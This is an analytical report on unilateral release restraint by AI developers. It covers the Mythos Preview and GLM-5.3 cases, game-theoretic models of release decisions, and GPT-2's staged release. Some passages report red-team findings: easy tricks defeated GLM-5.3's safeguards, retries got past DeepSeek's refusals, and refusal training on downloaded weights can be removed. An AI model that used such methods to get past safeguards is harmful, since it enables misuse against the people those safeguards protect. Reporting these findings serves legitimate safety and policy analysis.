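# Does Holding Back an AI Model Reduce Risk? Unilateral Release Restraint by Leading Developers

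## What holding back a model means, and what it could achieve or give up

AI developers normally sell access to a new model soon after they finish it, but occasionally one holds back a model it judges too dangerous for general release. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Only chosen companies and maintainers of critical software could use it. By September the Chinese developer Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. Later sections examine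 whether the months in between had any benefit.

Release restraint is a developer's choice to withhold, delay, stage or limit access to a model that it could release now, so a company that is still testing a model, or has too few chips to serve it, is not practising restraint. Restraint is unilateral when one developer practises it without an agreement with rivals or a legal duty. An episode in June 2026 falls at least partly outside that definition. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the US government allowed only citizens to access two Anthropic models, and Anthropic suspended access to one of them.

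### From fully closed to fully open

Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and giving it away. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of release. The dividing line is whether the developer releases the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone needs to run the model.

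| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Weaker versions first, or access that widens step by step | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A programming connection, sometimes with tools to adapt the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
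| Downloadable | The weights, without every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

The levels in the table do not quite form a single scale, because staging describes a path over time and can lead to any of the other levels. Who gets access is also a separate choice, as Solaiman acknowledges, because a hosted model can be open to every customer or only to people the developer has picked. Mythos Preview reached its users through an ordinary cloud connection, but it was unusual in being a restricted release, meaning that only selected, vetted users had access. A general release makes a model available to any customer, usually as a hosted service with safeguards. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, which covers the bottom two rows of the table.

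The step from the fourth row to the fifth is the only one a developer cannot reverse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the consultancy Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, points out that a developer can open a proprietary model later, but nobody can close a model once its weights are public. A developer that waits can therefore still choose whether to release the weights, but only while its security holds. In 2022 the weights of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the company began offering it as a hosted service, before it had released them.

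Holding back a model's release doesn't stop a developer from training it or using it internally. A developer could also decline to train a dangerous model, which would leave nothing to leak or steal, or train it but limit what its own staff do with it. Anthropic did neither with Mythos Preview. Its staff had used the model for weeks, and had used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, before the public heard of the scheme. Withholding a model this way creates an internal-public gap, a difference in capability between the models a company uses itself and those the public can use.

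### How much a release adds, and for how long

Disputes about restraint are mostly about how much harm a release would add and how soon somebody else's model would add it anyway.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied the idea to open-weight models, which they compared with closed models and with older technology such as web search. In studies of biological weapons, people with internet access and a 2023 chatbot obtained weapons-related information at about the same rate as people with internet access alone, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), so those chatbots added little. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk in most of them.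 Those findings concern models far weaker than today's. The *International AI Safety Report* also warns that if developers judge each release only against the last, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that developers never assessed as a whole.

Safeguards lower the risk of a model that people can already use. They include refusal training (teaching a model to decline harmful requests), filters, monitoring and account bans. Two Anthropic products from September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, show how much safeguards can change. According to mythos.one's user guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*, they are the same model. Fable is on general sale and either declines risky cybersecurity and life-science requests or passes them to other Claude models, while Mythos relaxes those limits for vetted users. Most of these safeguards require the developer to control access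 to the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that nobody can enforce monitoring or bans on every copy of a downloaded model, and that users who hold the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

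The catch-up lag is the time between a leading model and the first follower model that performs as well on a stated measure. A follower is a developer that reaches a capability after the leader. The measure has to be stated because the same model can have different lags on different measures. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of June 2026 to be level with a December 2025 model in overall capability and with a February 2026 model in hacking. By that assessment, the lag was six months in overall capability and four months in hacking.

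Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can shorten the lag because it can pass on capability without access to the original model's weights. Researchers at Graphistry, which had run a security evaluation of GLM-5.2, suggested that it might be a distillation of two American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The suggestion is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

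Defenders care about their head start, the time in which they can use a capability before attackers generally have it. This can be shorter than the catch-up lag because it begins only when defenders get access. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) traced what appears to be the fix to 25 March, 13 days before Anthropic announced the model.

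### How restraint could lower harm

Holding back a model reduces risk most directly by keeping it from people who would misuse it. The harm avoided is roughly the harm the release would have added each month, multiplied by the number of months until another developer releases a comparable model. It is smaller if good safeguards would have stopped most of the misuse anyway. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) ran simulated attacks on GLM-5.3 and found that easy tricks defeated its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same tricks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The testers work for Anthropic, so they were comparing their own company's product with a rival's. But if the difference is even roughly right, a hosted release with strong safeguards already blocks much of what withholding would block. A restricted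 release can also fail to keep others out, because approved users can share passwords or screens, as Solaiman notes, although the barrier still makes sharing harder.

Restraint might also slow followers down. A model that a few dozen organisations can query gives would-be copiers fewer outputs to train on than one with millions of customers. Developers can also withhold technical papers and training code, which Solaiman lists among the components that ease replication, though companies withhold these for commercial reasons too. Slowing followers would be valuable because the other benefits of restraint depend on how far behind they are. The effect is hard to verify, because outsiders rarely know what a follower trained on, and a follower may develop a similar model through its own research.

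Holding back a model can also give defenders time to repair software, which was the stated purpose of Project Glasswing. Unlike the other routes, this one has benefits that outlast the lag, because a flaw that defenders have fixed stays fixed after the follower's model arrives. The developer can also use the time to work on safeguards. Anthropic planned to try out new ones on a less dangerous model, so that its users could eventually deploy models as strong as Mythos Preview at scale. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, thought giving those teams extra time was "a reasonable trade-off". But Anthropic said in its announcement that defending the world's computer systems might take years, and that it expected AI capabilities to advance substantially within months. A head start of a few months is therefore enough, at best, to repair the most important software.

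Finally, one developer's restraint may set an example for others. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed the public release of the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, Axios reported that month. It gave a select group of partners access first, and the journalists Baptista and Chen wrote that its language echoed Project Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI later published its risk framework jointly with Z.ai, so Wagner has a connection to the company. The resemblance between the two schemes suggests that Anthropic's precedent influenced Z.ai, but Z.ai might have delayed without it, and a two-week delay is much less than what Anthropic did.

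### What restraint could cost

People who cannot get the model they want may settle for another with weaker protections. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that open-weight models became more attractive in 2026 as the US government and US companies tightened access to American ones. This is a commentator's interpretation, unsupported by user counts. A customer whom an American developer turns away gives up rather little by switching. On a composite index of nine tests, GLM-5.3 scored 60 at 68 cents a task, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the same publisher. Whether switching does harm depends on who switches. An accountant with a cheaper model endangers no one, but a provider can no longer monitor an attacker who switches to a private copy.

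Holding back a model loses its benefits, or at least delays them. A small security team outside the partner list has to defend its systems with weaker tools, even if nobody on the list will check its software. Tse and colleagues describe many more benefits of openness, such as adapting models to neglected languages and running them where sensitive data must stay on the premises. Kapoor and colleagues add research that needs direct access to the weights. Holding back an open-weight release gives up these benefits, but delaying a hosted product gives up few of them, because hosted access would not have provided most of them.

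The developer itself may lose income and influence. With less revenue it can buy less computing power for its next model, and rivals with more customers may have more say over industry habits and laws. This is a loss for the public only if the developer is more careful than whoever gains at its expense, and every developer believes that it is. The developer's loss is also smaller than it looks, because a restricted release can still bring income, publicity and influence. Anthropic gave its partners up to $100 million in credits and set a price for use after that. Willison observes that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", though he judges that the caution was probably warranted in this case. A company that decides who may use a powerful system also gains influence, and Solaiman counts this concentration of power as a main objection to closed release.

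Holding back a model also limits what outsiders can learn about it. Only the developer can study a fully closed system, Solaiman writes, and the examples it chooses to publish may make the model look better than it is. A restricted release helps because partners can report what they find. Even so, many of the software flaws behind Anthropic's claims were still unrepaired in April 2026, and for these the company published only cryptographic hashes, short codes that let others confirm later that nobody has altered the details. This was a sensible way to protect users of the flawed software, but it meant that the public had to take much of the case for withholding the model on trust.

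### Compared with what?

The size of these gains and costs depends on what the same developer, with the same rivals, would have done instead of holding back, so all the evidence has to be judged against that alternative. For the leading companies, a free download is usually the wrong comparison, though it makes restraint look most valuable. Solaiman found that by 2022 the more powerful language models, especially those from large companies, already tended to be closed. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, described Project Glasswing as a departure from the way companies had released proprietary frontier models until then. They had usually offered these models as a hosted service to any paying customer.

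The two cases of 2026 should therefore be compared with different alternatives. Without its two-week delay, Z.ai would have published the same weights two weeks earlier, with no way to recall them. Anthropic would probably have released its model as a hosted service with whatever safeguards it had ready in April, when it wrote that it still needed to make progress on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. How much misuse Anthropic prevented by holding back depends on how much those unfinished safeguards would have let through and how soon better ones could have replaced them.

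## What formal models say about one actor holding back

How much a developer achieves by holding back depends on what other developers then do. Philosophers and economists have studied this with simple mathematical games. The games leave out most of the complications of real releases, but they help to show which facts determine how much holding back achieves.

### The most optimistic actor decides

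Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All the members want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the step's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The step then happens whenever the most optimistic member favours it, even if the others are right that it is harmful. Larger groups tend to have a higher top estimate, so they make this mistake more often. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

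Let p be the chance that one developer's error is large enough to make a harmful release look good. If N developers err independently, the chance that at least one of them releases is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the true value of the release is −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A developer releases only if its error exceeds 1, so p = 0.159. With five developers, the chance of a release is 1 − 0.841^5, or 58%. If one of the five renounces release, the chance is still 50%. Four of the five would have to renounce it to bring the chance down to 16%.

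One developer's abstention appears to have little effect here partly because that developer would probably not have released anyway. If it would have, its restraint has a 50% chance of preventing the release, which is the chance that none of the other four goes ahead. But the game already assumes that a developer holds back when it thinks a release is harmful, and the other four remain as likely to release as before.

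The game fits open-weight models best, because a single release makes the weights available to anyone. It fits hosted models less well, because it assumes the harm is the same no matter who releases the model or how good the safeguards are. The game also ignores timing, so a rival's release five months later counts as cancelling the whole benefit of restraint. In reality, N, the number of developers able to release such a model, changes over time. When a leader finishes a model that nobody else can match, N is one, and the leader alone decides whether a model that capable is released until a follower catches up.

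### Remedies and objections

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. Members can share their evidence and reasoning, although this may spread dangerous information. Each member can correct their own estimate by assuming they are the most optimistic, because their choice matters only if everyone else declines to act. Or members can keep their opinions but leave the decision to an existing authority or a majority vote. Where no vote is possible, they can act on their best guess of the result.

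For the second remedy, Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each developer should be. If the true values of possible releases are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of two developers should release only when it estimates the value at more than 0.54. With four developers, the threshold rises to 1. In the example above, four developers who all follow this rule release the harmful model 9% of the time instead of 50%. If only one follows it, the model is released 42% of the time, which is one argument for agreements.

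*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse affects only naive actors. Rational actors realise that their choice matters only if everyone else has declined to act, which is evidence against acting. But if everyone held back for that reason, the others' silence would no longer be evidence, and each would again have reason to act on their own view. The stable outcome is that people who favour acting do so only some of the time. In the post's example, 15 scientists each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether to publish a paper, and one who favours publication goes ahead about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper then comes out 43% of the time, compared with 99% if the scientists are naive. Consulting each other helps far more, since a majority vote would publish the paper less than 2% of the time.

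All these figures assume that developers' errors are independent. The errors are probably correlated, because developers read the same research and run similar tests. If the errors in the five-developer example had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a release would drop from 58% to 41%. One abstention would then make even less difference, lowering the chance only to 37%, because a model that one developer would wrongly have released is also likely to look safe to another.

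Correlation weakens majority votes too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong in about one in 20 million cases, but with an underlying correlation of 0.5, all 14 were wrong in about 1.5% of cases. This problem may be severe for developers that ask AI models for advice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, while the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

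A different objection is that unilateral action has often done good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, argues that a rule of deference would add to the many pressures that already hold back innovators and dissenters. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their rule, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with access would presumably have objected. They reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that the curse may have usefully offset too much deference.

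Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that institutions often catch optimists' mistakes. A chemist can advance a doubtful drug candidate because later trials will screen it. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says all three apply to future AI. The comparison with drugs fails for open-weight models, since developers can't withdraw them if later tests find a problem.

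Companies also have motives other than the common good. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, note that self-interested actors can make the wrong choice even when they estimate the effects on others correctly. Suppose each of the five developers, for commercial gain, releases any model whose value to society it estimates to be above −0.5. The chance that at least one of them releases the harmful model rises from 58% to 84%, or to 77% if one developer abstains.

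The curse also works in reverse when any one member can block a good step, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. With the same numbers but a true value of +1, a project that needs all five members to agree fails 58% of the time. A joint pause in AI has this form because it fails if a single capable developer stays out. So does a release decision by a leader that nobody has caught up with. If the leader wrongly judges a beneficial release to be harmful, nobody else can supply the model. Bostrom and colleagues therefore advise a lone objector in such cases to be more willing to go along with the rest.

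### Racing to build the first powerful AI

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) study an earlier stage, when n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures hostility between the teams. When µ is high, skill matters more to winning than cutting corners does.

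A team that gives up some safety wins more often, but it also risks disaster in races that it would have won anyway. In the simplest case, none of the n teams knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the hostility between teams, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n. The two are equal when s = µ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that number is above 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they are more hostile to each other.

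The table shows the chance of disaster under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, for three levels of knowledge.

| Teams (n) | Hostility (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

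Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close will cut corners. But when hostility is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the capabilities than for each to know only its own, as in the third row. Adding teams can also lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because the weak teams that gamble are then less likely to win.

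Part of this model applies to release decisions. When every team knows every team's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Similarly, a developer well ahead of its rivals can hold back a finished model with less risk of losing customers than one with a narrow lead.

Other assumptions in the game that Armstrong and colleagues describe fit developing AI but not releasing it. The game has a single winner, but many released models can coexist. Disaster comes from the builder's carelessness, while the harm from a released model often comes from its users. Precautions in the game also slow the team down. A company that withholds a finished model can still use it to build the next one, so release restraint need not slow the race.

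*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result for deployment. Every player would suffer the same catastrophe, so the loss cancels out when they compare waiting with deploying, and even an enormous loss deters nobody. This result holds only if a developer cannot change the risk by waiting. If defenders repair software during the delay, waiting lowers the risk and the loss no longer cancels out.

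The finding that knowledge is dangerous may not hold in longer games either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a game by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make a measured pace harder to sustain. The results probably differ because teams in the 2013 game choose their precautions only once, while firms that can react to each other need to see that the other is also going slowly.

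### What a public warning tells a rival

A developer that withholds a model and explains why also reveals that it has built something powerful. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability and can publish a warning. Defenders respond by fixing the problem, but a rival may conclude that it is behind and bring forward its next project. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose the most when this happens, so they stay silent more often.

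If the laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, a voluntary warning always reduces the overall risk, because the laboratory would otherwise have kept quiet. This guarantee no longer holds when there are outside rewards, which Ding says include publicity. In one worked example with a moderate reward, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, and the risk of an accident still falls slightly. With a larger reward, the rival speeds up every time and the risk rises. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview brought the company much attention, so the guarantee may not apply to that case.

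Ding also finds that a confidential channel for warning defenders helps. In the example with the moderate reward, adding this channel cuts the share of public warnings the rival responds to from 61% to 8% and makes the fall in risk more than six times as large. A developer could do something similar by quietly withholding a model while helping defenders, but outsiders could not check its reasons.

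### When to release

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint, models when firms release their AI models. Two firms each develop an AI model that improves over time at a slowing rate. A firm earns the value of its AI model, discounted for the wait, multiplied by its market share. The firm that releases first gets the larger share. Poor AI models harm the public, but the firms ignore that harm.

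A firm without a rival would release its model once further improvement no longer justified the wait. When two firms compete, each wants to release just before the other. This moves the first release earlier, to the date at which leading with a poor model earns no more than following later with a good one. In Qi's baseline example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. A lone firm would release at time 2.40, competition moves the first release to 0.38, and the best time for society is 2.64.

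Qi concludes that a minimum quality standard can produce the best outcome, a tax on harm partly helps, and voluntary commitments help if they are credible. Qi also concludes that compulsory waiting periods backfire, because firms stop improving their models sooner so they can enter the queue first.

The derivations do not support all of these results. Qi has both firms releasing at 0.38, but an earlier proof in the same preprint shows that such a tie is unstable. Either firm would earn more by waiting, so the consistent outcome is one firm releasing at 0.38 and the other at 2.40. The claim about waiting periods rests on an algebra mistake. A fixed wait reduces the leader's and the follower's earnings by the same factor, so it does not affect a firm's choice between leading and following. The firms therefore stop development exactly when they would have without the rule, and release equally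 good models later. The result on quality standards still holds after these corrections. The result on commitments is close to an assumption, since Qi defines a credible commitment as one that a firm cannot break.

Qi's payoffs also imply, though the preprint does not mention it, that one firm could delay the first release without reducing its own payoff. If one of the two firms could bind itself not to release before 2.40, the other would have no reason to hurry and would release just before that date. The firm that bound itself would earn exactly as much as in the race. This would work only if the rival believed the promise and no third firm was free to rush.

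A bigger problem for this question is that Qi assumes better models do less harm. That assumption fits an unreliable product, but a model like Mythos Preview is dangerous because it is so capable.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a danger that grows with capability. One laboratory decides how many weeks defenders get a new AI model before attackers do. Defenders have to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. Giving both sides the model at once speeds up both, but attackers still have fewer steps to complete. Withholding it from everyone leaves both sides with the previous model. The best of the three options is to give only defenders early access. For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate an ideal head start of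 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate public release.

The ranking is more believable than the 24-week figure. GPT-5.1, an AI model playing five expert roles, estimated what each model can do. Landolt and colleagues also chose a cost of delay from the range in which a limited head start comes out best, which partly built in that kind of result. The game also leaves out rival developers, who could end the head start early by releasing a comparable model.

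### A simple account of a delay

None of these games counts everything that a delay changes for the public. A rough account has four terms:

Net gain = direct harm avoided + later harm removed by repairs − harm from users moving to less guarded models − benefits lost

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a follower matches the withheld model after five months. During that time, a general release would have caused 4 units of harm a month. Withholding the model leads some users to switch to less guarded models, which causes 1 unit of harm a month, and deprives the public of benefits worth 3 units a month. Repairs made during the delay prevent another 12 units of harm after the follower's model arrives.

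| Case | Direct harm avoided | Repairs | Users switching | Benefits lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay with repairs | 20 | 12 | −5 | −15 | 12 |
| No repairs | 20 | 0 | −5 | −15 | 0 |
| Safeguards would have halved direct harm | 10 | 12 | −5 | −15 | 2 |
| Same safeguards, no repairs | 10 | 0 | −5 | −15 | −10 |

A longer lag changes whether restraint helps or hurts only if defenders use the extra time to make repairs or the monthly figures change. Otherwise, every term grows in proportion to the lag, so doubling it from five months to ten would leave the second case at 0 and take the last one from −10 to −20.

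All four terms are hard to measure. For direct harm, a researcher would need to know how much risk a general release would add each month with the safeguards then available, and how long other developers would take to catch up in the dangerous skill itself. Nobody can observe misuse of a model that the public never had, so researchers have to estimate the risk from similar released models and from tests of their safeguards.

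The value of repairs depends on how many serious flaws defenders fixed that attackers would otherwise have exploited, and on how many computers got the fixes. Counting every flaw defenders found would overstate that value, as would counting repairs that would have happened just as soon after a general release.

The harm from switching depends on how many would-be users chose a less guarded model because of the delay, how many of them meant harm, and how much more harm they could do with that model. Sales figures for rival models would not be enough to measure this, since many customers would have switched anyway.

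Lost benefits are the difference between what people would have done with the withheld model and what they did with the next best one. Work that users postponed counts for less than work they never did. The researcher would also have to express all four terms in the same unit, and so decide, for example, how many months of better software tools are worth one prevented attack on a hospital.

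## Withheld text, image and voice models, 2019 to 2024

Some of the facts needed to judge a delay are now available for models that developers held back between 2019 and 2024, because other developers eventually released equivalents and people have had years to misuse them. All of these models are weak by current standards. The best documented case is GPT-2, a text generator that the American laboratory OpenAI announced in February 2019.

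### GPT-2's four stages

GPT-2 continued any text a user gave it by repeatedly predicting the next word. Given a few lines about unicorns in the Andes, it produced a fluent news story with an invented biologist, although a good result often took several tries. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions with a technical paper and withheld the three larger ones, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

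In February OpenAI promised only to discuss the matter again in six months. By May it had a plan called staged release. Because larger versions write coherent text more reliably, OpenAI would study the effects of each version before publishing the next larger one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's own account of the process.

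| Month in 2019 | Version released (parameters) | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, and a model contract for sharing with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a stronger detector |

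Fear of misuse was only part of OpenAI's motive for withholding the model. Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with many of the people involved, quotes a senior OpenAI employee who said that the decision was also "a symbolic thing". Staff expected far more capable models within a few years and wanted the field to practise caution before it mattered. They also hurried because they wanted to shape the discussion before others released a similar model. In January 2019, Google researchers had mentioned long, realistic articles as an exciting use of such a model.

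### What OpenAI did with the nine months

Four outside groups studied the larger versions under contract. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news stories out of 10. OpenAI reported average scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. It cited the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model. By this measure, the August release of the 774-million version mattered more, since it accounted for over three quarters of the total gain.

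A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing, including white supremacist and jihadist texts. The retrained models produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. Anyone with the weights could have done the same, and no safeguard in the model would have stopped them.

The work on detection was less reassuring to OpenAI. Its best detector recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time. If 1% of a million posts were machine-written and the detector was right about 95% of posts of either kind, it would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones. OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. The Middlebury group found a more modest use for detectors that miss most machine-written text but almost never flag human writing. If such a detector flagged even 1% or 2% of the posts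 from a network of accounts, that could be reason to suspect the network.

OpenAI also monitored forums where disinformation and hate campaigns are often organised for signs of misuse. According to Solaiman and colleagues, people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but most showed little technical understanding, few had explicit plans, and the monitors found no sign of anyone writing the necessary software. OpenAI attributed the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of its own announcement. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, call this an attention hazard, meaning that a warning can give people an idea they would not otherwise have had. In this case, those people apparently could not use the idea. OpenAI conceded that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

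### Who else could build it

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. Other developers had therefore needed very little time to catch up, and the delay depended almost entirely on whether those groups chose to publish. This is close to the situation Bostrom and colleagues describe, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone.

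Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, was the first to announce a plan to publish a replication of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that the work took 200 hours and €600 to €800, on top of computing power that Google provided free and that Leahy later valued at about $43,000. The post set a release date of 1 July unless somebody gave a convincing reason against it. OpenAI's policy head, Jack Clark, explained the dangers of disinformation in a call, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligent AI, then argued that GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless but that the field would someday need a habit of respecting other people's safety concerns. This persuaded Leahy not to publish.

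Leahy's change of mind is an example of the first remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose, which is to share reasons before acting. It prevented little harm directly, because his model turned out to be far worse than the original.

In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish a full-size copy of GPT-2, two days after the third stage of OpenAI's release. On standard tests it generally scored between OpenAI's two largest versions. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, put the cost of the computing at about $50,000 and stressed that neither student had experience with language models. It argued that others could easily do the same, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. Shevlane found that the students used about $500,000 worth of free computing over ten attempts, the first of which was the best. Gokaslan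 thought that a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. The students had emailed GPT-2's creators with technical questions and got no reply, so nobody at OpenAI had the chance to make the argument that had persuaded Leahy.

Google had a commercial reason to be generous. Gokaslan told Shevlane that for a while its chips were much easier to use for such models than its rival NVIDIA's, and that student projects advertised this. Google's cloud team did, however, ask the Brown students to release their model quietly. NVIDIA responded with software for training even larger models on its own chips. Both companies profit when more people train large models, so they could undermine OpenAI's caution without opposing it.

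Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success that kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months. The figure depends on which rival model counts as comparable, and on whether a determined attacker could have persuaded a researcher to share one earlier. OpenAI held back its largest version for almost nine months, and for the last eleven weeks of that period anyone who wanted a similar model could download the students' copy. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

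### Followers, defectors and shut-out researchers

Several developers copied OpenAI's restraint, though few copied all of it.

| Developer | Model | What it released |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own GPT-2 model, early 2019 | Nothing larger than OpenAI had already released |
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover, May 2019 | Training code and smaller versions at once, the largest version to researchers by email, everything in September |
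| AI21 Labs | HAIM, mid-2019 | A version with 345 million parameters |
| NVIDIA | Megatron, August 2019 | Code, without the weights |
| Salesforce | CTRL, September 2019 | Everything, at 1.6 billion parameters |

Companies held back for different reasons. AI21 thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger but deferred to colleagues who had considered it carefully. An employee of Hugging Face, a company committed to openness in AI, told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair to OpenAI because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2. An OpenAI employee attributed NVIDIA's decision to fear of bad publicity. OpenAI's example therefore led some rivals to hold back even when it did not change their beliefs. Holding back was easier for companies than for universities, because managers can stop an employee from publishing.

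Salesforce departed most clearly from release restraint when it released CTRL. The model let users choose the style and subject of the text, including posts in the manner of a conspiracy forum, which removed one of the weaknesses that had made GPT-2 harder to misuse. Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum for AI developers and civil society groups, but did not contact OpenAI's policy team. It also asked users to avoid a list of harms, but admitted that the request had no legal force.

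Withholding a model can lead others to build and release a similar one, as happened with Grover. Rowan Zellers and colleagues wanted to study machine-written disinformation and asked OpenAI for access to GPT-2. OpenAI offered them an interface to one of the middle versions, without the weights. They decided this was too little for their research, so they built Grover in about two months and trained it specifically to write fake news. Readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. Zellers sent the largest version to researchers who asked for it, after searching for their names on Google. The Brown students, who had also wanted to study GPT-2 but had no access, later built their copy from Grover's code.

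The most practical complaint about OpenAI's decision was that too few researchers had access to the model. Only four partner groups could use it in a field of thousands, and some researchers resented that journalists had tried it first. VentureBeat reported the objection that withholding the model hurt scientists who could not afford to build their own. Wider access under contract might have removed the motive for at least two of the copies, but it would also have created more places from which the weights could leak.

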